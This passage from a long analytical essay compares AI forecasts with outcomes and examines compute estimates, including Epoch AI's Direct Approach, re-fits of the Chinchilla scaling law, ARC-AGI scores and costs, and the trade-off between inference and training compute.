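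Spending on the largest training run had clearly passed the superforecasters' median forecast for 2050 by July 2026. The growth rates used in the spreadsheet implied that nobody would train a model as large as Grok 4 until the mid-2030s.

### How the groups did on other questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Four of the questions were about what AI could do. The percentages are the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcome.

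| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts did better on all four questions. If the results were independent, the experts' probabilities would make all four together about 65 times more likely than the superforecasters' would. They aren't independent, because the same improvement in language models lies behind all of them, so the experts' record is closer to one good forecast than to four.

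Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000.

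Individuals in both groups were also less accurate than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was still no evidence that the median was more accurate than the trend rule.

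An earlier contest had the opposite result. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked superforecasters to predict the best MATH score in June 2022. They predicted about 13%, but the actual score was 50%. According to Cotra and Piper, Steinhardt had expected even slower progress. A year later, the results for MATH and MMLU both fell near the middle of Steinhardt's own forecast ranges.

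### Superforecasters, researchers and company leaders since 2025

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared more recent forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found a similar ordering. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted would take six months generally took six to 18 months.

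Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had reached $100 billion by July. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd forecast a score of 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast among experts, superforecasters and the public. Models reached 53% a year before that date.

AI researchers also made a very large forecasting error. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026.

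Company leaders see models before release and decide how much to spend on the next ones, so a chief executive who predicts a huge training run may be describing a plan rather than showing forecasting skill. This advantage probably matters more for compute than for anything else in Todd's comparison, which is mostly about AI's capabilities and revenue.

### A specialist forecast of chip supply

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI largely automates AI research within about two years, came with a detailed forecast of computing power. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, worked through the supply chain to find what would limit production. Wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, would not, because AI chips had used at most 3% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the main manufacturer, in 2023. The limits were high-speed memory and the process of joining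 memory to processors. Dean expected capacity for each to double every year, then took off a factor of 1.2 for increasingly difficult manufacturing:

1.65 (chip production) × 1.35 (performance for a given chip area) ≈ 2.25× a year

At that rate, the world's stock of AI computing power would grow from the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100 chips in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Dean also expected the leading company's share to rise from about 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027. If the share grew at a constant rate, it would be about 8% at the end of 2025.

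| | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in computing power of chips sold | 2.2× to 2.3×, 2024 to 2026 | about 2.5× |
| Leading company's share, end of 2025 | about 8% | 10% to 15% (OpenAI) |
| Yearly growth in the leading company's costs | about 3× | 3× at OpenAI, 4× at Anthropic (compute only) |

Dean's forecast of 2.25× growth a year was a little below Epoch AI's later estimates of 2.5×. Over two years, the difference compounds to only 23%, or about three months of growth. Dean was forecasting a short way ahead, using factory plans and spending that companies had already announced, so this doesn't show that anyone could do as well over 20 years.

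Forecasts about training runs are harder to score. Dean expected the leading company to give training runs only about a fifth of its computing power in 2027, which would still be over 20 times as much as in 2024. The largest known run is Grok 4's, from 2025. Outsiders can't tell whether a larger one has followed, because companies publish little. Epoch AI labels even its figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, another 2025 model, "speculative".

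### Did the specialists know more?

Only five to seven AI experts in the tournament answered each compute question. To get a usable sample, Hadshar pooled them with other experts, which gave 14 to 21 people per question, about a third of whom worked in fields such as biosecurity or nuclear weapons. Even AI experts may not know what chips and training runs cost. The experts' median forecast for the largest training run was less than twice the superforecasters', and the outcome was many times higher than both.

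Cotra had thought about the questions much longer than most participants and did far better on spending. But she wasn't a hardware specialist and, as she acknowledges in her report, had not read the chip industry's price forecasts. It helped that she asked how much a company could afford to spend if it thought transformative AI was within reach, while many forecasters started from current costs and added a modest increase.

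A more serious problem is that anyone who expected rapid growth would have looked accurate in these years. People may choose a field because they expect a lot from it, which would fit the climate results, where the experts were more optimistic and more wrong. The ranking in Todd's comparison could also mostly reflect optimism. Optimism doesn't explain everything, because company leaders overshot, and most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment or GDP so far. Still, a single period of rapid growth can't show whether forecasters understood its causes or were just enthusiastic.

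The evidence for specialists' measurements is better than the evidence for their opinions. In 2023, a few months after the tournament closed, Epoch AI published a calculation that the cost of training runs had grown about 3.1× a year from 2009 to 2022. If the $10 million at which one team thought costs were stuck had grown at that rate for three years, it would have reached about $300 million in 2025, which is far closer to the actual cost than either group's median forecast. Starting from GPT-4's true cost instead gives about $1.5 billion, which is three times too high but still closer than the superforecasters' median.

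## The Direct Approach: a compute requirement from text-prediction error

Four months after the tournament closed, *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) proposed a way to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI without a comparison to the brain. Barnett and Besiroglu, who worked at Epoch AI, called their method the Direct Approach because it starts from measured scaling laws for language models.

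Their central assumption is that "indistinguishability implies competence". If an expert can't tell a model's scientific papers from a scientist's, the model must have the abilities needed to write such papers. The question is then how much text the expert has to read to tell them apart. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a chess grandmaster who needs 250 moves, on average, to tell a program from another grandmaster. Most games end sooner, so the program probably plays at least about as well as a grandmaster.

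### What a judge learns from each token

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, in units called nats. Part of the loss is the floor, set by the unpredictability of human text, and training can remove the rest:

loss = unpredictability of human text + removable loss

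The removable part of the loss is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is also the rate at which an ideal judge gathers evidence about whether a person or the model wrote a text. This judge knows exactly how likely each is to write any given token, and starts with even odds. A token that a person is twice as likely to write doubles the odds that a person wrote the text. Each token therefore adds to or subtracts from the logarithm of the odds, and for human text the average change per token equals the removable loss.

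To reach odds of ten to one, the total has to reach ln 10, or 2.3 nats:

tokens needed ≈ 2.3 / removable loss

Halving the removable loss doubles the amount of text the judge needs.

### The Chinchilla law

The next step is to find how removable loss falls with compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, had measured this at DeepMind while looking for the best way to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. With *N* for parameters and *D* for training tokens, they fitted:

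loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant 1.69 is the floor, which they interpret as the unpredictability of natural text. The second term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the third is the error due to limited training. They concluded that developers should increase size and text equally, whereas most had been putting extra compute into size. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of the parameters of DeepMind's earlier Gopher and over four times the text, for about the same compute. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. The formula gives:

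- Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens): 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30 nats of removable loss, so an ideal judge needs about 8 tokens
- Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens): 0.08 + 0.16 = 0.25 nats, so the judge needs about 9

Nine tokens is a short sentence. A scientific paper is about 5,600 tokens long on average, by Epoch AI's estimate, and for the judge to need that many, the removable loss would have to fall to 0.0004 nats. With the best split between size and text, the law simplifies to a single term in training compute, as Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, works out:

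removable loss = 1,070 / C^0.154

Solving for 0.0004 gives about 6 × 10^41 FLOP, which is more than Cotra's median for the whole of evolution. The figure is this large because the exponent is small. Doubling the length of text multiplies the compute required by about 90, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by about 3 million.

### Re-fitting the constants

In 2024 Epoch AI checked the constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have DeepMind's data, so they reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots on a published chart. Their fit was:

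loss = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

They found that DeepMind's paper had rounded the exponent for data from 0.2849 to 0.28, and that its fitting software had stopped before reaching the best fit, as one of the lead researchers confirmed. The original constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind's other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla itself. The new constants also give about 20.

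With these constants, Chinchilla's removable loss is 0.16 nats instead of 0.25, and an ideal judge needs 15 tokens. That is a modest change for a model close to the data. For the 5,600-token paper, the requirement falls from 6 × 10^41 to 2 × 10^38 FLOP, a factor of over 3,000. (The rounding accounts for only about a factor of two.)

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that DeepMind's advice on splitting compute holds up well, which is reassuring for companies planning a training run. But the Direct Approach depends on how quickly the last of the removable loss disappears, and the advice doesn't depend much on that. Even the re-fit involves arbitrary choices, because it starts from the same grid of trial values as the original, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls that grid's limits and spacing "entirely heuristic".

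### Allowing for human judges

Real judges don't know the exact probability of every token, so Barnett and Besiroglu estimate the evidence a person takes from each token by dividing the ideal judge's evidence by a "slowdown factor". A judge with a slowdown of 10 has to read ten times as much as the ideal judge.

Epoch AI had no measurement of this factor, so it polled its staff and settled on a median of 53, with a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th percentile of 290. Liu later made a rough estimate from an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was human. Players guessed correctly 60 to 70% of the time after seeing roughly 30 to 50 tokens, which amounts to 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. The Chinchilla law implies that an ideal judge would have got about 0.14 nats per token from GPT-4, so Liu puts the slowdown between 5 and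 14. The game used several models, and its players were amateurs with little time. Experts with time to study a paper would presumably do better, so their slowdown would be even smaller.

For a 5,600-token paper, the choice of judge changes the requirement far more than the re-fit does:

| Judge | Slowdown | Removable loss needed | FLOP, original constants | FLOP, re-fitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
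| Ideal | 1 | 0.0004 nats | 6 × 10^41 | 2 × 10^38 |
| Liu's estimate, roughly | 10 | 0.004 | 2 × 10^35 | 4 × 10^32 |
| Epoch AI's median | 53 | 0.02 | 4 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^28 |
| Epoch AI's 85th percentile | 290 | 0.12 | 6 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^24 |

The requirement falls as the judge gets worse, and in the last row it is less than the compute xAI used for Grok 4. But fooling a judge that bad is weak evidence that a model can do science. The central assumption is convincing only for good judges, and the requirement for those is enormous.

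Epoch AI was also unsure how long the text should be. Its 80% interval runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a median of about 21,000. Combining the median length with the median slowdown gives a central requirement of about 2 × 10^34 FLOP with the original constants, or 6 × 10^31 with the re-fitted ones.

If the two guesses are independent, the 80% interval for the requirement covers about 18 orders of magnitude, even with the scaling law held fixed. Barnett and Besiroglu had criticised Bio Anchors because its distribution spanned more than 20. But they had a better way to address the uncertainty, because people can measure a slowdown factor. They proposed showing volunteers a text one word at a time and paying them to stop as soon as they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it.

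### From the requirement to 2029

Epoch AI built an interactive model that combines this distribution with forecasts of spending, chips and algorithmic progress. Epoch first reduced the probability of requirements that existing training runs had already met. Then, because the method is supposed to give an upper bound, it moved every requirement closer to 10^25 FLOP, about the size of the largest training run at the time. It did this by multiplying each requirement's distance from 10^25, measured in orders of magnitude, by five-sevenths. This step alone reduces a requirement of 2 × 10^34 FLOP to about 4 × 10^31.

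By default, spending on the largest run starts at $61 million in 2023, and algorithmic progress starts from the ImageNet estimate of about 2.5× a year. With these settings, the model gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050, with a median of 2029 and a 90th percentile of 2084. The same model gave medians of 2052 and 2065 with the tournament's inputs, so slower growth alone can move its date by two or three decades.

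Epoch AI did not present 2029 as its own forecast. In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, Barnett gave a personal estimate of the compute requirement, about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 methods, give or take three orders of magnitude. His median date was 2045, which allows for regulation and other delays, and for slow progress in robotics.

Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, reran an earlier version of the calculation with the re-fitted constants and got earlier dates. It also found that fairly small changes to the slowdown and the length of text could push the median decades later.

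Liu used the same scaling law but reached a conclusion that sounds very different, mostly because of a different assumption about growth. With a slowdown of 10 and a paper of 4,000 words, Liu calculated that a model would need 2 billion times GPT-4's compute, at a cost of about 200 years of world GDP, and concluded that the first AGI would not be a scaled-up GPT. But that cost applies only if neither chips nor methods improve. If effective compute grows tenfold a year from GPT-4's training in 2022, it will increase by a factor of 2 billion in a little over nine years, by about 2031.

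### Is it really an upper bound?

Barnett and Besiroglu call the result an upper bound because imitating people perfectly is harder than doing their work. A Go program can beat every human player while making moves no human would make. A model that writes papers to fool a judge also has to reproduce human habits of style that are irrelevant to the science. Epoch AI calls the bound "soft" and doubts that it is more than a few orders of magnitude too high if language models remain the main approach.

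The bound could still be too low if the scaling law fails so far beyond the data it was fitted to. The central requirement of 2 × 10^34 FLOP is more than eleven orders of magnitude larger than any training run in DeepMind's fit. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight curve in their results, which made projections from small models differ from those from large models, and they left studying the curve to later work.

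The floor is also uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate it with a standard error of 0.03 nats, but with Epoch AI's median slowdown, a model has to get within about 0.02 nats of it to pass for a scientist over the length of one paper. Researchers could therefore train a model that met the target and be unable to tell from its loss.

The law also assumes an unlimited supply of fresh text. At 2 × 10^34 FLOP, the best split between model size and training data requires about 2 × 10^18 tokens, more than 50,000 times as many as DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Epoch AI suggested that models could write additional training text. Training on such text may well make a model more capable, but it seems unlikely to teach the model to write more like a person.

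The requirement is probably also too low because the formula assumes that every part of a text gives a judge equal evidence of whether a human or a model wrote it. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found that text often keeps getting more predictable as the reader sees more of it, up to at least 10,000 characters, and that models learn this long-range structure only gradually. A judge might therefore learn more from the fifth page than from the first.

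The loss measures how well a model predicts human text, whereas the judge has to catch the model's own text. Suppose a model's only fault is that one token in a thousand is something no person would write. Its removable loss is then 0.001 nats, and by the formula an ideal judge needs 2,300 tokens. But the judge would see the first impossible token after 1,000 tokens, on average. Raising that average to 2,300 tokens would take over 200 times the compute.

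A more basic objection is that for some tasks, indistinguishability does not imply competence. A chemistry paper might report the melting point of a new compound. If nothing earlier in the text determines the number, even a perfect predictor can only choose a plausible one. A judge who sees only the text can't tell that nobody measured it. More compute can't fix this, because the uncertainty about the melting point is part of the prediction error that no model can remove. An AI that does chemistry needs access to a laboratory and training that rewards it for finding the right number.

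### What AI has done with less compute

Reinforcement learning provides that kind of training. It rewards a model for results, such as a program that passes its tests or a proof that a computer can check, whether or not the answer looks human-written. A model can therefore become competent at a task long before its writing becomes indistinguishable from a person's. This supports the claim that the Direct Approach gives an upper bound on the compute needed, at least where computers can check the answers. But it also makes the bound less useful, because once developers train for results, the error in predicting human text no longer shows how close a model is to doing the task.

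Mathematics is the clearest case. One example is OpenAI's solution to a Millennium problem. Another is the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved in 2026 using an unreleased Anthropic model, according to Jack Clark's newsletter. The conjecture, open since 2008, concerns when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and the proof checker Lean accepted it.

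Outsiders don't know how much compute Anthropic used to train the model. Suppose it was ten times as much as Grok 4, or 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Four years of better methods since 2022 would make that equivalent to 4 × 10^29 FLOP if efficiency tripled each year, or 5 × 10^31 if it rose tenfold each year. The central requirement with the original constants is 400 to 50,000 times higher. With the re-fitted constants it is at most about 150 times higher, and only slightly higher at the faster rate of progress.

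So the bound has held for mathematical research, though perhaps by a smaller margin than the original constants suggest. Mathematics needs no laboratory, and software can check a proof, so this is little evidence about whether the bound holds in sciences where people have to run experiments. The comparison also leaves out the compute the system used during its three days of work, because the Direct Approach includes only training compute.

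## ARC-AGI: how much compute at run time a score takes

A trained model can often do better if it computes for longer before answering. ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests, is useful for measuring this because its organiser, ARC Prize, publishes what many of the scores cost. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested one OpenAI model at two levels of inference compute, one 172 times the other.

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find this fairly easy. Two people who tried the private test puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Four years of larger training runs raised language models' scores only from 0% for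 GPT-3 to 5% for GPT-4o.

### One model at two levels of compute

OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, which means that it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives its results on 100 unpublished puzzles, with 6 attempts at each puzzle and then with 1,024:

| | 6 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
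| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

An attempt took about 56,000 tokens in both runs, so the extra computation went into more attempts, not longer ones. OpenAI hasn't said how large o3 is. If o3 used 10^11 FLOP per token, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro does, each puzzle took about 3 × 10^16 FLOP in the lower-compute run and 6 × 10^18 in the higher-compute one.

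Using 172 times as much compute cut the error rate roughly in half, from 24.3% to 12.5%. If another 172-fold increase halved it again, a score of about 94% would cost about $780,000 per puzzle, but two results are not enough to establish a trend.

The dollar figures also depend on the price per token. ARC Prize has since recalculated them at a later OpenAI price of $80 per million tokens, but one line of its table, for a different set of puzzles, still seems to use an older price of about $600 per million. At the older price, the two runs would have cost about $200 and $34,000 per puzzle.

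ARC Prize argued that giving an older model like GPT-4 more compute at run time could not have produced o3's results, and that the gain came from a new kind of model. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles.

### What later scores cost

ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but harder puzzles. At least two members of the public solved each one. ARC Prize (2025) lists several 2025 systems whose costs differ by more than 100 times. The company Poetiq got the highest score by running Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a refinement loop, a program that has the model propose a solution, test it and revise it. This raised Gemini's score from 31% to 54% and multiplied its cost by 38.

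ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so players have to discover both the controls and the goal. People can solve all of them. The best model at first scored 0.50%, according to R&D World. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 later set a record of 1.5%, and its run on 55 games cost more than $10,000, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that by 24 July the next model in that series held the record with 30.2%.

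ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September results for Astra, which ARC Prize tested in two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it has written for itself. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features OpenAI built for this purpose. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one.

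| Test and date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle or game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, December 2024 | o3, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $26 |
| | o3, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| ARC-AGI-2, December 2025 | best contest entry | 24% | $0.20 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | 54% | $31 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard, mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | over $180 |
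| ARC-AGI-3, standard, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | about $475 |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | about $340 |

(The costs per game assume that the September test also had 55 games. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.)

Astra sometimes achieved a higher score for less money. In the standard setup, it scored 35.2% for $49,791 with reasoning turned off and 62.7% for $26,098 at the highest reasoning setting, probably because reasoning before a move prevented wasted moves. The setup mattered even more. On the games that Astra solved in both setups, the adapted one used 49% fewer tokens, so better software around the same trained model roughly halved the inference it needed. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports a similar effect for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public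 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

By 20 November, ARC Prize's *Results* page showed several models at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC-AGI-3 score comes from the adapted setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The *Results* page gives no costs, so readers can't use it to tell how much the cost of matching an older score has fallen.

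Even with cost figures, the comparison over time would be imperfect, because a model trained on similar puzzles needs less computation to solve a new one. ARC Prize suspects that developers' training data now contains a lot of ARC material. Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code correctly in its reasoning although the prompt didn't mention it.

### How inference can stand in for training

The simplest method is longer reasoning. According to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a study from a fellowship at MIRI, a non-reasoning model would need about ten times the training compute to match a reasoning model of similar scale on some science and mathematics tests. But models don't always need the extra reasoning. On one ARC puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000.

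A system can also make many attempts and keep one that passes a check. If each attempt succeeds with an independent probability *p* and the check is reliable, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

In the earlier illustration of OpenAI's scaling law for programming problems, a thousandfold increase in training compute raised the pass rate from 10% to 66%. Ten attempts by the original model would raise it to 65%, if a test can identify a working program.

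Without such a test, the system might choose the most common answer. This helps if the model is usually right and its wrong answers differ from one another, but if the most likely answer is wrong, more attempts won't correct it. ARC puzzles provide a partial check because a proposed rule has to reproduce the example pairs. A refinement loop like Poetiq's can therefore reject rules that fail on the examples before it submits an answer.

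Teams of agents combine these methods. Each agent is a copy of a model that works through many steps, and the copies can divide up a problem, try different approaches and share what they find.

CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters, does all its training at run time. It starts from random settings for each puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes on a gaming graphics card. ARC Prize reports that it solves 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, four times GPT-4o's score, though the two may not have been tested on the same puzzles.

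### Exchange rates, from Hex to language models

The cleanest measurement comes from Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. An AlphaZero program also searches possible continuations before it moves, and the user can change the size of this search after training.

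On a 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute let Jones cut the search about 15-fold without losing strength, until the program was examining only a single position. In logarithms, strength stayed the same along the line:

log(training compute) + 0.85 × log(inference compute) = constant

Jones had expected inference to need much less compute than the training it replaced, and was surprised that the rate was so nearly even. But the rate compares proportions, and the absolute amounts of compute are very different, because a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all of them.

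Villalobos and Atkinson looked at more methods and tasks in Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023). Their estimates vary widely by task:

| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute | Training compute falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10–100× | about 10 |
| Reasoning in steps, or work that splits into easier parts | 100–1,000× | about 100 |
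| Answers that are cheap to check, with many attempts allowed | 100,000–1,000,000× | 1,000–10,000 |

The first row excludes tasks that depend on particular facts, since a model can't reason its way to a fact it never learned. The last row is the least certain, because Epoch AI got it by extrapolating results from AlphaCode, a DeepMind programming system, over twice the range of the data.

These estimates predate reasoning models, but the newer evidence is broadly similar. Ruiloba Portilla compared models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million, which is 14 times as many, or 1.2 orders of magnitude more (Ruiloba Portilla reports 1.4). But smaller models use less compute per token. If the number of parameters grows as the square root of training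 compute, the smaller models need only about 4.5 times as many FLOP for inference.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, says that ten times the inference compute often helps as much as 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute. This estimate summarizes the Hex and Epoch AI results, so it isn't independent evidence. Ord has also used OpenAI's charts for AIME, a mathematics contest, to compare inference with reinforcement learning. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives this comparison little weight, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis and the charts have few data points.

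### Where extra inference stops helping

Run-time compute can replace training compute only over a limited range. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* puts this range at a few orders of magnitude in many cases. Villalobos and Atkinson reanalysed Hex and found that weak programs could replace a tenfold increase in training with about 40 times the search, more than Jones reported. The range shrank near perfect play, and at perfect play only one combination of training and search worked. Larger networks could not reach that level without search.

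On programming problems, the benefit of making more attempts depends on how many the system may submit. If it may submit only ten, it has to guess which are best, and AlphaCode's score levelled off as the number of attempts grew. Extra attempts could make up for only about a tenfold reduction in training compute, and doing so took 28 times as much inference compute. With unlimited submissions, the score was still rising after a millionfold increase in attempts. But on an easier mathematics test, results flattened even with unlimited submissions, so Epoch AI suspects that programming scores eventually would too. The formula for repeated attempts doesn't account for this limit because it assumes that every attempt has some chance of success.

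Ruiloba Portilla found that language models' scores plateaued as token use rose in every half-year of releases, and the runs that used the most tokens usually didn't score best. Newer models could generally use more tokens before reaching the plateau. The study also compared two OpenAI models released together, one trained with nine times the compute of the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a hard test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on an easier test. A small model may therefore be able to reach a moderate score by using more tokens, but not a very high one. The study didn't cover repeated attempts with a checker, where extra inference should help most.

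### One score, several requirements

Suppose a model trained with 10^27 FLOP can do a certain large project with 10^20 FLOP of inference. Suppose also that Jones's exchange rate holds over three orders of magnitude, and that a dollar buys 10^18 FLOP, roughly the 2025 figure. The same result is then available in several ways:

| Training compute | Cost of training | Inference per project | Cost per project | Cheapest option for |
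|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | $1 million | 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP | $340,000 | up to 28 projects |
| 10^25 | $10 million | 2.3 × 10^22 | $22,500 | 29 to about 4,300 |
| 10^26 | $100 million | 1.5 × 10^21 | $1,500 | about 4,300 to 640,000 |
| 10^27 | $1 billion | 10^20 | $100 | more than 640,000 |

A task can now be done with different combinations of training and run-time compute, and the best combination depends on how often people will use the model. Somebody who wants one proof should use less compute for training and more at run time. A company with millions of customers should do the opposite, and companies have moved in that direction. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models have been shrinking by about 40% a year relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute.

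The date also becomes a range. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a developer reaches 10^24 FLOP about 4.3 years before 10^27. The project would cost $340,000 at the earlier date and $100 at the later one. Within the range where inference compute can replace training compute, each tenfold increase in the inference budget brings the date forward by about 1.2 years. Forecasters therefore need to specify a budget when they predict when AI will be able to do something.

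Most of the earlier forecasts had no such curve. Moravec, Kurzweil and the chess forecasters set a required running speed. OpenAI's GPT-4 predictions, Bio Anchors and the Direct Approach set an amount of training compute, with no option to replace part of it with extra inference. The three tournament questions that matched Cotra's inputs didn't cover inference either.

This omission tends to make forecast dates too late. If extra inference could have saved a factor of 100 in training compute, the Bio Anchors dates would move about five years earlier at growth of 2.5× a year, or two years earlier at 10×. Extra inference may also partly explain why the length of tasks AI can complete has grown faster since 2024. But applying this correction on top of a rate of algorithmic progress that already includes the gains from reasoning models would count those gains twice.

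### The Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 shows how much compute can go into inference. The problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, was whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it, using a model that was not available to the public. They had an answer about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to convert the proof into a form a computer could check.

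The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem, more than 2,000 times what o3 used per puzzle in its expensive run. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that all 300 billion tokens from the wider effort on this and other problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The Navier–Stokes share of that is $6.5 million.

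That is a lot for one answer but very little compared with a training run. If the model used 10^12 FLOP per token, ten times DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate, generating those tokens took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and training Grok 4 took nearly 4,000 times as much.

The computation that the problem itself required is harder to estimate. OpenAI started the effort after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and that OpenAI denies having seen that work. A hint about the method could have greatly reduced the search.

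If the question is when AI would solve such a problem at any price, the answer is now September 2026. On a budget of $1,000, the date is later and depends on how fast inference gets cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. The price would fall from $6.5 million to $1,000 in about four years at the slowest rate, a little over two years at the median and 16 months at the fastest. These rates come from benchmarks, so they may not hold for research mathematics.

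### How much inference the world can supply

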